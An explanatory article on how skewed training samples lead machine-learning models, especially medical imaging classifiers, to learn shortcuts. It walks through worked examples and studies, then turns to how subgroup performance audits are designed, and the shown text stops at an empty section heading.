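# Shortcut learning from skewed training data, and what subgroup performance audits can detect

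## Shortcuts, skewed samples and subgroup audits

Shortcut learning is the tendency of machine-learning models to rely on features that predict the right answer in their training data but stop doing so when conditions change. A subgroup audit compares a model's error rates across groups, usually of people, to find out whether the model serves some of them worse. Many shortcuts come from unrepresentative training data, and auditors often have to test models on data with the same flaw.

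The standard illustration of shortcut learning is Clever Hans, a horse exhibited in the early 1900s by Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher. Hans tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof. In 1904 a commission of thirteen, including a veterinarian and a circus manager, looked for trickery and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions. Hans answered 50 of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner but 2 of 35 when he could not, and he failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer. Pfungst worked out that people unknowingly tensed slightly as the taps approached the right number and relaxed when Hans reached it. The commission had been right that nobody was cheating, but it took a change of conditions to show that Hans could not do arithmetic.

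Image classifiers can similarly rely on the background to recognize cows. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) tested a commercial image-tagging service on three photographs of cows. It tagged one on an Alpine pasture as "cow" with 99% confidence, but for one on a beach it returned water, beach and seashore, and no animal. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) turned this into a thought experiment in which a network trained on photographs of cows on grass and camels in deserts classifies green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. Later writers sometimes retell this thought experiment as a finding.

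Beery and colleagues measured the effect on wildlife cameras. Their classifier mislabelled 19.06% of new images from camera sites it had trained on and 41.04% of images from unfamiliar sites in the same region, which had a similar mix of species. Cropping each picture to the animal roughly halved both error rates, but the rate at unfamiliar sites was still more than twice the rate at familiar ones, so the surrounding scenery explains only part of the difference.

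### Shortcuts and spurious correlations

A spurious correlation is an association between a feature and the label (the answer the model should give) that results from how the data arose or were collected and may not hold elsewhere. A shortcut is a feature that a model relies on and that predicts the label in the training data but not when conditions change. Many papers use the terms interchangeably, but *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes them. The distinction matters for an audit because a spurious correlation is a property of the dataset, while a shortcut exists only once a model relies on that correlation. Two models trained on the same data can therefore differ in whether they use the shortcut.

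Steinmann and colleagues trace spurious correlations to two origins. Some exist in the world, since waterbirds do spend more time near water. Others come from sampling. If every waterbird photograph in a collection carries a photographer's signature and no landbird photograph does, the signature predicts the bird only in that collection. A training sample like this is skewed, meaning that some combinations of attribute and label are more or less common in it than in the population where the model will be used. An attribute can be anything about a case, such as a patient's age or the scanner that took the image.

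*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists scanner artefacts, acquisition protocols, hospital workflows and demographic imbalance as possible sources of shortcuts in medical imaging. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe a well-known case in which a classifier detected pneumonia well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital from cues such as a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, and could then predict pneumonia fairly well from how common it was at that hospital. *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (2025) reports that sex and race can also act as shortcuts in classifiers that diagnose Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, although a human reader may be unable to see these attributes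 in a scan as they could a metal token in an X-ray.

### The dispute over what counts

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if two things vary together by chance or because a third drives both, rather than because one causes the other. Machine-learning researchers seldom use this causal definition. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, coded 287 papers and found it in only 12. More often, papers called correlations spurious because they fail to generalise to new data (44%), are irrelevant to the task (36%), are harmful (28%) or are ones a human would not use (18%), with some papers counted more than once. The causal definition would also rule out good predictors. In Bell and Wang's example, tides and bright nights both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, but the brightness of the night is a reasonable guide to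 the tide and will probably remain one.

Medical AI researchers disagree about what counts as a shortcut in practice. Some count any reliance on a non-causal feature, and work on attributes such as race has often done the same. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) use a narrower definition for sensitive attributes in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*. They count an attribute's effect as shortcut learning only if it changes fairness, meaning equal performance across patient groups, without considerably improving performance. Their reason is that a model that ignored sex or skin tone might diagnose worse, since breast cancer is more common in women and melanoma in people with lighter skin.

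That is a good objection to the broad definition, but the narrow one also has a problem, because a shortcut improves performance for as long as the skew lasts. When Brown and colleagues deliberately strengthened the link between age and fluid around the lungs in their data, the models' average score for ranking sick patients above healthy ones rose from 0.882 to 0.901 (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance). They attributed the rise to the extra information that age then carried. So the narrow definition works only if "performance" means performance in the population where the model will be used, and an auditor may have no data from that population.

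Failure to generalise is probably the most useful criterion for an audit, because it concerns what will happen to future patients. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) similarly defines spurious correlations as ones that tend to change when real-world data shift. But Bell and Wang point out that researchers rarely specify which new data they mean, and no rule holds under every possible change. Calling a feature a shortcut is therefore a claim about a particular change, such as a new hospital or scanner, and whoever makes the claim should name that change.

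*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field has no unified formal definition of shortcut learning, and proposes comparing two features by how the model performs on samples where they conflict. When a shortcut conflicts with the true label, these samples are the mismatched cases, such as the cow on the beach or the sick patient whose X-ray lacks the usual cue.

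### Why a held-out test set can miss a shortcut

Training usually means making the average error on the training data as small as possible. For n examples, each with an input x and a label y, the training algorithm adjusts the model f to reduce

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where the loss ℓ is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Nothing in this expression separates the cow from the pasture. It contains inputs and labels, and any feature that brings the average down can help. Arjovsky and colleagues describe the result as the absorption of every correlation in the training data. The average is also forgiving towards rare cases: if 95 of 100 cows stand on grass, a rule that fails on the other five has an error rate of only 5% on cows.

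To check what a model has learned, developers set aside part of the data before training. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) describes the usual split into a training set to fit the model, a validation set to monitor progress, and a test set that developers should use only at the end. The split is normally random, so the test set is in-distribution, meaning its cases come from the same distribution as the training data. Such a test is good at catching a model that has only memorised its training examples.

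A random held-out test set cannot easily catch a shortcut, because the random split copies the skew into it. If 90% of the cow photographs in a collection show pasture, about 90% of those in the test set will too, and a rule that uses only the background will classify them correctly. A larger test set from the same source only gives a more precise estimate of the same misleading accuracy.

In a toy example of shortcut learning, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but when the researchers moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned the locations. At least three rules would have passed the first test: classifying by shape, by location, or by the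 number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Distinguishing between these rules requires out-of-distribution data, meaning images drawn from a different distribution than the training images.

Random shuffling also discards evidence that a developer might have used. Arjovsky and colleagues mention MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose makers mixed the writers evenly between training and test data. The original collection recorded different writers under different conditions, and comparing them could have shown which patterns held for all writers.

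### How the data can change

A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained or audited on and the data it meets in use. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, give a convenient way to write down the kinds that matter most for subgroups. They treat a population as a mixture of groups, typically attribute-by-label cells. With one attribute (the X-ray carries a scanner tag or does not) and one label (sick or healthy) there are four cells. If P_g is the distribution of cases within cell g, then

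P_train = Σ α_g P_g  and  P_use = Σ β_g P_g

where α_g and β_g are the cell's shares in the training data and in use. Cases within a cell look the same throughout, and only the shares change. They can change in several ways:

- Group proportions shift when a model developed mainly on older patients goes to a clinic that mainly sees younger ones.
- Label frequency shifts when a disease becomes more common over time or differs between regions, which *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) calls prevalence shift.
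- A correlation shift occurs when the association between a feature and the label weakens, vanishes or reverses. *Mind the GAP* (2024) cites chest X-rays whose text font went with the diagnosis in the training data and may not do so in the test data.

Some shifts do not fit this scheme. Castro and colleagues describe a model that is trained on high-resolution MRI scans and then applied to images from weaker scanners, so the images themselves differ within every cell.

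Yang and colleagues also show where a shortcut enters the prediction. They split the input x into core features, which reflect the label itself, and an attribute a. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(y | x) = [P(x_core | y) / P(x_core)] × [P(a | y, x_core) / P(a | x_core)] × P(y)

The last factor is the label frequency. The middle factor measures how much more common the attribute is among cases with label y than among all cases with the same core features. If tags are equally common on the X-rays of sick and healthy patients, this factor equals 1 and the tag makes no difference. If mostly sick patients have tags, the factor for the label "sick" is above 1 when the image has a tag and below 1 when it doesn't. A model that has learned those values will overestimate the risk of tagged patients and underestimate that of untagged ones after the hospital changes its tagging practice.

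A correlation shift can be hard to notice from totals. It may change only which patients have the tags, so that half the patients are sick and half the images are tagged both before and after the shift.

### What a subgroup audit computes

A high overall score can hide a system's complete failure on one group. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, imagine 100 test cases, 90 from one group and 10 from another. A system that is right on all the cases from the larger group and none from the smaller is still 90% accurate. Reporting performance separately for each group, which they call a disaggregated evaluation, reveals the failure. They avoid the word "audit" because in other industries it means an official examination that also covers procedures and documents. "Subgroup audit" is a looser term for the performance comparison alone.

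For a model that flags patients as sick, the basic figures are these:

| Measure | What the auditor computes within each group |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly |
| Sensitivity, or true-positive rate | The share of sick patients whom the model flags |
| False-positive rate | The share of healthy patients whom the model flags |
| Calibration | How well predicted risks match actual frequencies: of the patients with a predicted risk of 30%, about 30% should be sick |

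The auditor then calculates the gap between groups, such as sensitivity for men minus sensitivity for women. Many studies also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the group where the model does worst. Yang and colleagues warn against relying on it alone because they found a trade-off between worst-group accuracy and other measures, such as worst precision (precision is the share of flagged patients who are really sick). How large a gap must be to be meaningful depends on the choice of groups and the number of cases in each.

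One common standard combines two of the measures. Equalized odds holds when sick patients have the same chance of a flag whichever group they belong to, and healthy patients do too. With Ŷ for the model's prediction, Y for the true label and A for the group, the condition for any two groups a and b is

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = y)  for y = 0 and y = 1

The standard requires equal sensitivity across subgroups when y = 1 and equal false-positive rates when y = 0. Brown and colleagues call their measure of departures from this equality "separation". The standard concerns only differences between subgroups, so a model that is equally bad for all of them meets it.

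All of these figures describe the data the auditor has. Suppose a model relies on the scanner tag, and the tag is as closely associated with disease in women as in men. The model may then make equally few errors for both sexes, so the audit finds no problem. At a hospital that doesn't use the tag, the same model would miss sick patients of both sexes. The hospital can't count on noticing these errors because, as Castro and colleagues point out, data in actual use come without true labels to check the predictions against.

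Whether a comparison of groups on today's data can reveal a shortcut before the data change depends largely on which groups the auditor compares. Sensitivity among untagged patients is the accuracy in one attribute-by-label cell, sick patients without a tag, and those are mismatched cases. If the audit data contain enough of them, an auditor can find the errors before the change by grouping patients by tag. Grouping the same patients by sex would average those errors with the results for other patients.

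## How a skewed training sample teaches a model a shortcut

A model can learn a shortcut even when its training works correctly, because the shortcut may be the most accurate rule available on a skewed sample. An example with round numbers shows how this happens and how strong the skew has to be.

### A scanner tag that predicts disease

Suppose a hospital wants a model that reads X-rays and flags patients with a disease. Half the patients in the population are sick. A true sign of the disease appears on the X-rays of 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones, so it agrees with the diagnosis 80% of the time. Some scanners also add a tag, which appears on half of all X-rays and has no connection with the disease or the sign in the population. The hospital also records each patient's sex, which has no connection with the disease, the sign or the tag.

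The training sample doesn't reflect this population. Sick patients with a tag and healthy patients without one always enter it. Mismatched patients, who are sick without a tag or healthy with one, enter with probability 1/9. This could happen unintentionally if most sick patients in the collection came from a ward whose scanner adds tags, and most healthy ones from a clinic whose scanner doesn't.

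Among 1,800 patients from the population, the tag matches the disease in 900. All 900 enter the sample, but only 100 of the 900 mismatched patients do, so the tag matches the disease in 90% of the sample's 1,000 patients. As in the population, half the patients in the sample are sick and half have tags, so the totals look balanced.

| What the X-ray shows | Sick | Healthy | Share who are sick |
|---|---|---|---|
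| Tag and sign | 360 | 10 | 97% |
| Tag but no sign | 90 | 40 | 69% |
| Sign but no tag | 40 | 90 | 31% |
| Neither | 10 | 360 | 3% |

The most accurate classifier picks the more common diagnosis in each row, so it flags all patients who have a tag and no others. It is wrong about 100 patients and scores 90%. A classifier that used only the sign would be wrong about 200 and score 80%. Using both doesn't improve on the tag alone, because once the tag is known, the sign never changes which diagnosis is more common.

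Log-odds show why. The odds of disease are the number of sick patients for each healthy one, and taking logarithms turns the evidence from separate features into a sum. Before anyone looks at the X-ray, the odds in the sample are 1 and their logarithm is 0. Among patients with the same diagnosis the tag and the sign are independent, so Bayes' theorem gives

ln [P(sick | X-ray) / P(healthy | X-ray)] = ± ln 9 ± ln 4

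The first term is positive if the tag is present and negative if it is absent, and the second term depends on the sign in the same way. The tag term has magnitude ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9, about 2.20, and the sign term has magnitude ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, about 1.39. When they conflict, the tag outweighs the sign by about 0.81, which gives odds of 9 to 4, or the 69% in the table.

The sign still affects the predicted risk, which is 97% for a tagged patient who has it and 69% for one who doesn't. At the classifier's 50% threshold, the sign doesn't change who is flagged, but a hospital that flagged everyone above 30% would also flag untagged patients with the sign.

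A logistic regression, a simple model that adds up a weight for each feature, would learn these same weights from a large enough sample. Collecting ten times as many patients in the same way would only make the estimates of those weights more precise. In the population, the tag matches the disease half the time, so the rule that scored 90% on the sample does no better than chance, while the sign would still be right 80% of the time.

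The tag determines whom the classifier flags only if it agrees with the disease more often than the sign does. In this example, that happens whenever mismatched patients enter the sample with a probability below 1/4. If the sign instead agreed with the disease 95% of the time, it would contribute ln 19, about 2.94, and the best classifier on the same skewed sample would flag patients by the sign alone.

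Real models often rely on shortcuts more than the calculation predicts. By that calculation, a model should use a shortcut only when the shortcut is more informative than the true features.

### Why real training can favour a shortcut even more

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained a neural network to tell whether a small red square in an image was bright or dark. The brightness of the square completely determined the label, and the brightness of the background agreed with the label in 98% of the training images. The network learned to use the background almost exclusively, although by the calculation above, a feature that is always right should outweigh one that is right 98% of the time. On test images in which background and label were unrelated, its accuracy was 51.1% overall and 1.8% in the worst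 of the four combinations of background and label.

The model's worst-group accuracy rose to 88.3% after the researchers added edited images to its training data, so it was capable of doing better. The method relied on a second model, trained on balanced data, to label the edited images, though.

The usual explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn features that are easy to extract and neglect harder ones that predict just as well. Delzer and Bender found some support for this using photographs of celebrities. When the shortcut was a watermark, worst-group accuracy was 7.3% in one version of the dataset and 1.0% in another. When it was the person's gender, which a network has to infer from several facial features, the figures were 38.2% and 40.6%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the shortcut's simplicity, because the tasks also differed. The watermark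 was correlated with smiling, and gender with blond hair.

Models also learn shortcuts that are no easier to extract than the true features, so simplicity bias can't be the whole explanation. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) looked for causes that remain in tasks without any obvious difficulty. In their tasks, a simple linear rule can predict the label perfectly from the core feature, and the shortcut has only two values, such as the presence or absence of a tag. They found two reasons models still rely on the shortcut, which they call geometric skew and statistical skew.

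### Geometric skew

In a simple first example, each case has only two numbers, a core value and a tag value, and each is +1 or −1. The core value always equals the label, while the tag value equals it with probability p. All the data lie on four points. A max-margin classifier draws the dividing line that stays as far as possible from the nearest training point. Here it ignores the tag, however strongly the tag correlates with the label, because a line that depends only on the core value is at distance 1 from all four points, and tilting it would bring it closer to some of them.

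Real images don't sit on four points, and some are harder to classify than others. This matters because the max-margin classifier is also the one with the smallest weights that still give every training case a score of at least 1 on the correct side. (The size, or norm, of a set of weights is the square root of the sum of their squares.) The argument then goes as follows:

1. Separating many images by their core features takes larger weights than separating a few. Nagarajan and colleagues observed this for handwritten digits and small photographs. They didn't prove it, but they suspect that larger collections contain more of the rare, difficult cases.
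2. In a skewed sample, matched cases form a large majority and mismatched cases a small minority. A classifier that used only core features would have to separate all of them, so it would need large weights.
3. If the classifier puts some weight on the tag, the tag does much of the work for the majority. The core weights then only have to be large enough for the minority.
4. Relying partly on the tag therefore makes the total smaller, and the max-margin classifier does exactly that.

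Let r be the norm of the core weights needed for the minority divided by the norm needed for the whole sample. For a tag with values +1 and −1, Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the weight on the tag lies between two bounds:

1 − 2√r ≤ w_tag ≤ 1/r − 1

As mismatched cases become rarer, r falls towards 0 and the lower bound on the weight rises towards 1. At a weight of 1, flipping the tag changes a case's score by 2, which is enough to move it from +1 to −1, on the wrong side of the line. If matched and mismatched cases are equally common, r is close to 1 and the upper bound keeps the weight close to 0. For values of r in between, the bounds are loose. The lower bound is negative whenever r is above 1/4, so it doesn't show that the weight is positive.

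### Statistical skew

Even on the four-point dataset, a model trained by gradient descent can begin by learning the tag almost as fast as the core feature. Gradient descent, the usual training method, starts with small weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the loss. Every case has about the same loss at the start, so the first adjustment to each weight is proportional to how well that feature agrees with the labels on average. This agreement is 1 for the core feature and p − (1 − p) for the tag, or 0.8 if the tag matches the label 90% of the time.

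Further training corrects this only slowly. The mismatched cases now have the largest losses, but the adjustments shrink along with the losses and are small by the time the model classifies everything correctly. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the tag's influence relative to the core feature declines only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time. Halving the influence therefore requires squaring the training time, such as from a thousand steps to a million. The decline also starts from a higher level when the skew is stronger. Their upper bound contains the factor ln(p/(1 − p)), which is ln 9 when p is 90%, the same as the tag's log-odds in the X-ray sample.

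The four points are simple enough to solve by hand. With the exponential loss that Nagarajan and colleagues used, the weight on the tag settles at ½ ln 9, about 1.1. The core weight keeps growing, roughly as ln t, so the tag's relative influence shrinks but never disappears. The classifier still gets all four points right, but it can fail if the tag changes in strength as well as direction, for example if a new scanner prints it much more brightly.

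To test whether statistical skew also affects neural networks, the researchers had to separate it from geometric skew. They built a control dataset from two copies of a set of images, adding a shortcut that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other. For the experimental dataset, they repeated the agreeing images until they outnumbered the others by 10 to 1. Repetition adds no new points, so both datasets had the same geometry. Networks trained on the experimental dataset relied more on the shortcut than those trained on the control, for handwritten digits and for small photographs with a coloured line.

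Another of their experiments shows that checking only for attributes correlated with the label can miss a problem. They trained a network to distinguish cats from dogs on photographs that mostly had a blue tint and sometimes a green one. The tint had no correlation with the animal, but accuracy still fell by at least 20% when all the test photographs were green. Nagarajan and colleagues attribute this to a correlation, invisible in the pictures, between the label and part of the difference between two colour channels.

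They showed that linear models on these easy tasks use the shortcut only when there is geometric or statistical skew. They don't claim this for deep networks on realistic tasks, where partly informative features, like the sign in the X-ray example, are another reason models use the shortcut.

### Larger models and memorised exceptions

One remedy is to give the rare mismatched cases more weight in training. If the four attribute-by-label cells in the X-ray sample count equally, the tag rule has a weighted error of 50%, because it is right in two cells and wrong in the other two. The sign rule has a weighted error of 20%, because its error is 20% in every cell. A model limited to one of these rules would now learn the sign rule.

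Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, found that upweighting rare groups stopped working as models grew. They used photographs of celebrities, in which blond hair was correlated with being female, and of birds, in which waterbirds usually appeared against water. The smallest upweighted model for hair colour had a worst-group error of 25.6%. Larger models made fewer errors on average, but their worst-group error rose above 60%. For birds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, while models large enough to fit every training image had worst-group errors of at least 42.4%.

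A model large enough to fit every training example is called over-parameterised. Sagawa and colleagues explained their result by how many examples such a model has to memorise. In the X-ray sample, a model that uses the tag must memorise 100 exceptions to fit every example, while one that uses the sign must memorise 200. If training favours solutions that need less memorising, a large model will use the tag. Upweighting can't prevent this, because the loss on the exceptions is close to zero once the model has memorised them, and multiplying it by nine makes no difference. The memorised answers don't help with new patients, so the model relies on the tag to classify them.

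They tested the explanation in a simulation where they controlled both the skew and how noisy each feature was. Large models had higher worst-group error than small ones only when the majority group was big enough and the shortcut was less noisy than the core feature. When the groups were equal in size, large models no longer did worse. They also proved a version of the result for linear models, though under an extreme skew in which at most 1 training example in 2,001 is mismatched.

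By the same reasoning, discarding some of the data could help. If the hospital kept only 50 patients from each cell, the tag rule would leave 100 exceptions among 200 patients and the sign rule only 40. To classify hair colour, Sagawa and colleagues trained a large model on only 3.4% of the training photographs. Its worst-group error was 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best upweighted model, which used all the photographs. The two models' average errors were about the same.

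The study's finding that bigger models learn more shortcuts applies when the rare groups are upweighted. With ordinary training, worst-group error was high at every size. However, Delzer and Bender's more recent experiments fit the memorisation account. In seven of their nine cases, the network classified every training image correctly, including the mismatched ones, but still did badly on new mismatched images.

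### Pneumonia and the hospital behind the X-ray

The same process occurred with real patients when a pneumonia classifier learned to recognise hospitals. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The rate of pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

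AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia above one without it. A model trained on Mount Sinai and NIH data together had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from the two hospitals, but 0.815 in Indiana. Its AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone, so much of its apparent skill came from ranking one hospital's patients above the other's. A rule that ranked patients only by hospital had an AUC of 0.861.

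A network trained to recognise the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. The metal token helped, but removing it wouldn't have hidden the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 regions per image, on average, were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

Because the hospitals also differed in their patients and in how they defined pneumonia, this comparison can't show that the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem. Zech and colleagues therefore built five artificial samples of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every sample, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and the rate was the same for men and women. The samples differed only in how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

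| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at these two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more unequal the rates, the better the model looked at the hospitals that supplied its training data. This is strong evidence that skew alone can produce both the shortcut and the good test result that hides it. The evidence that skew made the model worse in Indiana is weaker, because the Indiana data contained only 39 X-rays with pneumonia and the 95% confidence intervals for 0.732 and 0.641 overlap.

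Training at a single hospital might not avoid the problem either. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell X-rays taken on portable scanners in the inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

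Some shortcuts might not show up when a model is tested at a new hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a model trained to detect collapsed lungs may learn to detect the tube instead. It could pass a test at any hospital that uses this treatment and still miss patients who have just arrived in the emergency department and don't have a tube yet.

### What standard training does with small, skewed samples

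Zech and colleagues had over 100,000 images, but many medical datasets are much smaller, and Delzer and Bender chose their conditions to resemble these. For each of four tasks, they used 1,000 images, with 800 for training and 200 for validation. In one version of each dataset, the shortcut agreed with the label in 98% of images of both classes. In the second version, the shortcut was evenly split in one class and skewed 98 to 2 in the other, so only one combination of class and shortcut was rare. Each rare combination had 8 training images and 2 validation images. A fifth dataset, of microscope images of ovarian follicles, kept its natural skew.

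| Task | Shortcut | Validation accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright or dark square | Background brightness | 97.5% and 92.0% | 1.8% and 12.0% |
| Smiling or not | Opacity of a watermark | 94.0% and 77.5% | 7.3% and 1.0% |
| Blond or not | Gender | 92.0% and 89.0% | 38.2% and 40.6% |
| Healthy or cancerous tissue | Colour cast of the hospital's slides | 99.0% and 88.5% | 9.2% and 42.1% |
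| Early or growing follicle | Size of the follicle | 89.3% | 48.1% |

Where a row has two figures, the first is for the version with the skew in both classes. Worst-group accuracy was below 10% in four of the nine cases. The tissue images are the most troubling of these because they come from real hospitals, and the skew could arise if one hospital mainly screened healthy people and the other mainly treated cancer. A developer who saw only the validation accuracy of 99.0% would have had good reason to be satisfied, but the same network scored 55.3% on a test set with equal numbers of images from each combination of hospital and class.

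Grouping the validation images by attribute and label would have given a warning in most cases, but a crude one. With two images in a rare group, the model's measured accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

A skew of 98 to 2 is severe, and the researchers created it deliberately, so these figures don't show how often standard training fails. The follicle example may be a better guide to ordinary conditions. Size agreed with the correct class in about 82% of the 1,507 images, close to the 80% reliability of the sign in the X-ray example, and the network still did no better than chance in the worst cell. But the test set contained only about a tenth of the images, so the accuracy estimate for that cell is imprecise.

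### Whether pre-training and scale remove shortcuts

Delzer and Bender trained their networks from random weights. Most developers now start with a pre-trained model, which has already learned general features from a large collection of images or text, and fine-tune it on their own data. Pre-training could plausibly reduce shortcut learning, because a model that can already recognise complicated shapes would be less likely to rely on a watermark.

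Whether a better model would avoid the shortcut depends on why the true features are less informative than the shortcut. Suppose an inexperienced model gets the diagnosis right from the sign in the X-ray only 80% of the time because it reads the sign badly. A pre-trained model that read the sign correctly 95% of the time would rely on it, even after fine-tuning on the skewed sample. But if 80% is the most that anyone could get from the X-ray, the tag would still predict the diagnosis more accurately than the sign, even for a better model.

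The medical evidence shows that pre-training isn't enough to prevent shortcut learning. Zech and colleagues started from a network pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and it still used the hospital an image came from to predict pneumonia. The bird classifiers in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments also used features from a pre-trained network. Neither study trained the same model with and without pre-training, so neither shows whether pre-training reduced the reliance on shortcuts.

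Pre-trained models that identify the app or type of activity behind encrypted network traffic have a similar problem. Encryption hides the content of the data packets, so the models have little to use except surrounding details. In *Bias in the Shadows*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe these models as the most accurate available but prone to shortcuts, and cite earlier findings that some relied on packet timestamps. Timestamps can identify an app within one dataset but become useless when a device randomises them or turns them off. Several developers now remove addresses or timestamps before training, but Wang and colleagues argue that a standard list of fields to remove won't fit every dataset.

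Early evidence from language models suggested that scale can help. BERT and similar models from around 2018 to 2020 often labeled one sentence as contradicting another because it contained a word like "not". In their training data, negation was common in contradictory pairs. Larger versions of these models still lost accuracy when the test sentences came from a different distribution, but they lost less than smaller versions did. This doesn't contradict Sagawa and colleagues, who increased the size of their models without giving them any more pre-training and measured the effect on upweighted groups. Because the language model results are old, they are limited evidence about current systems.

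A current language model can often do a task from instructions alone, without fine-tuning. That removes one source of shortcuts, because the model isn't trained on the hospital's skewed sample. It may still have learned other shortcuts from its original training text, and Steinmann and colleagues note that large language models do rely on unwanted biases in their data. If the hospital does fine-tune the model on its 1,000 patients, the tag will again agree with the diagnosis in 900 of them.

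## Running a subgroup audit

Before computing any error rates, an auditor makes most of the decisions that determine what a subgroup audit can find. Barocas and colleagues discuss these decisions using face recognition as an example, and most of the decisions also apply to the X-ray model.

Suppose the hospital audits that model on 1,000 held-out patients from the same skewed collection, and the model flags every patient who has a tag and no one else. As in the training sample, 100 of the patients are mismatched, with 50 who are sick but have no tag and 50 who are healthy but have one.

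### The use, the harm and the tolerance

The auditor should first write down who will use the model, on which patients, and which error does the most harm. At the hospital, a missed patient goes untreated, while a false alarm leads to a second scan. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition system at a workplace entrance, where a false match lets in a stranger and a false rejection locks out an employee. An audit that measured only one of these errors would leave out the one that matters most to either the employer or the employees.

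The next choice is between a confirmatory and an exploratory audit. A confirmatory audit tests a hypothesis fixed in advance and has to account for every other factor that could affect performance, so it is practical only for a few groups. An exploratory audit can cover many more groups, but its findings are tentative until checked on new data. Barocas and colleagues classify most well-known disaggregated evaluations as exploratory.

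The auditor also needs to decide how large a gap is acceptable, because a large enough sample will reveal gaps too small to matter. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, test whether a gap exceeds a tolerance instead of whether it differs from zero. They distinguish between a regulator about to penalise a developer and a hospital looking for early warnings. The regulator needs to avoid false accusations, so its test should rarely declare a violation even when the true gap equals the tolerance. The hospital loses more from a missed problem than from a false alarm, so it can accept more false alarms near the tolerance.

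With a tolerance of five percentage points, the regulator would look at the lower confidence limit for the gap. A limit above five points shows a violation. A limit between zero and five shows that a gap exists, but not that it exceeds the tolerance.

Developers can test a model before release and examine its parts. Outside auditors may be more credible, but they can often only submit inputs and observe outputs. Either way, the audit should also cover the steps that run before the model. Barocas and colleagues point out that testing face identification only on images where software has already found a face hides the face detector's failures. If the hospital's software rejects blurry X-rays, the audit should likewise count the patients it rejects.

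### The evaluation data

Barocas and colleagues compare four sources of data:

| Source | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| An existing dataset | Quick and cheap | Often has too few people from rare groups, or no group labels |
| Data scraped from the web or elsewhere | The auditor can pick sources that balance the groups | Uncertain licences and consent, and someone must label the groups |
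| Data from where the system is used | Reflects the people and conditions there | May have few people from some groups, and conditions are hard to vary |
| Newly collected data | The auditor controls the groups and conditions and can ask people which groups they belong to | Slow and expensive |

Gender Shades, a 2018 study of three commercial systems that classify gender from photographs, shows why existing data may not be enough. Women with darker skin made up only 7.4% of one standard dataset and 4.4% of another, so the researchers built a new dataset from the official portraits of parliamentarians in three African and three Nordic countries.

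A new sample from the hospital where the model is used would have the same skew as the training data. X-raying some of the ward's patients on the clinic's scanner would be more useful.

Other differences between groups can also distort the comparison. An auditor can leave them as they occur in practice, hold them constant, or test a range of values. Holding them constant gives a cleaner comparison, but it can hide the problem. If the hospital compared men and women using only tagged X-rays, the model would find every sick patient of either sex. Testing a range of values is the most informative option, but it needs the most data, and the values must vary separately. If everyone who wears glasses was photographed in poor light and nobody else was, no analysis can show whether the glasses or the light causes the errors.

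### Which groups to compare

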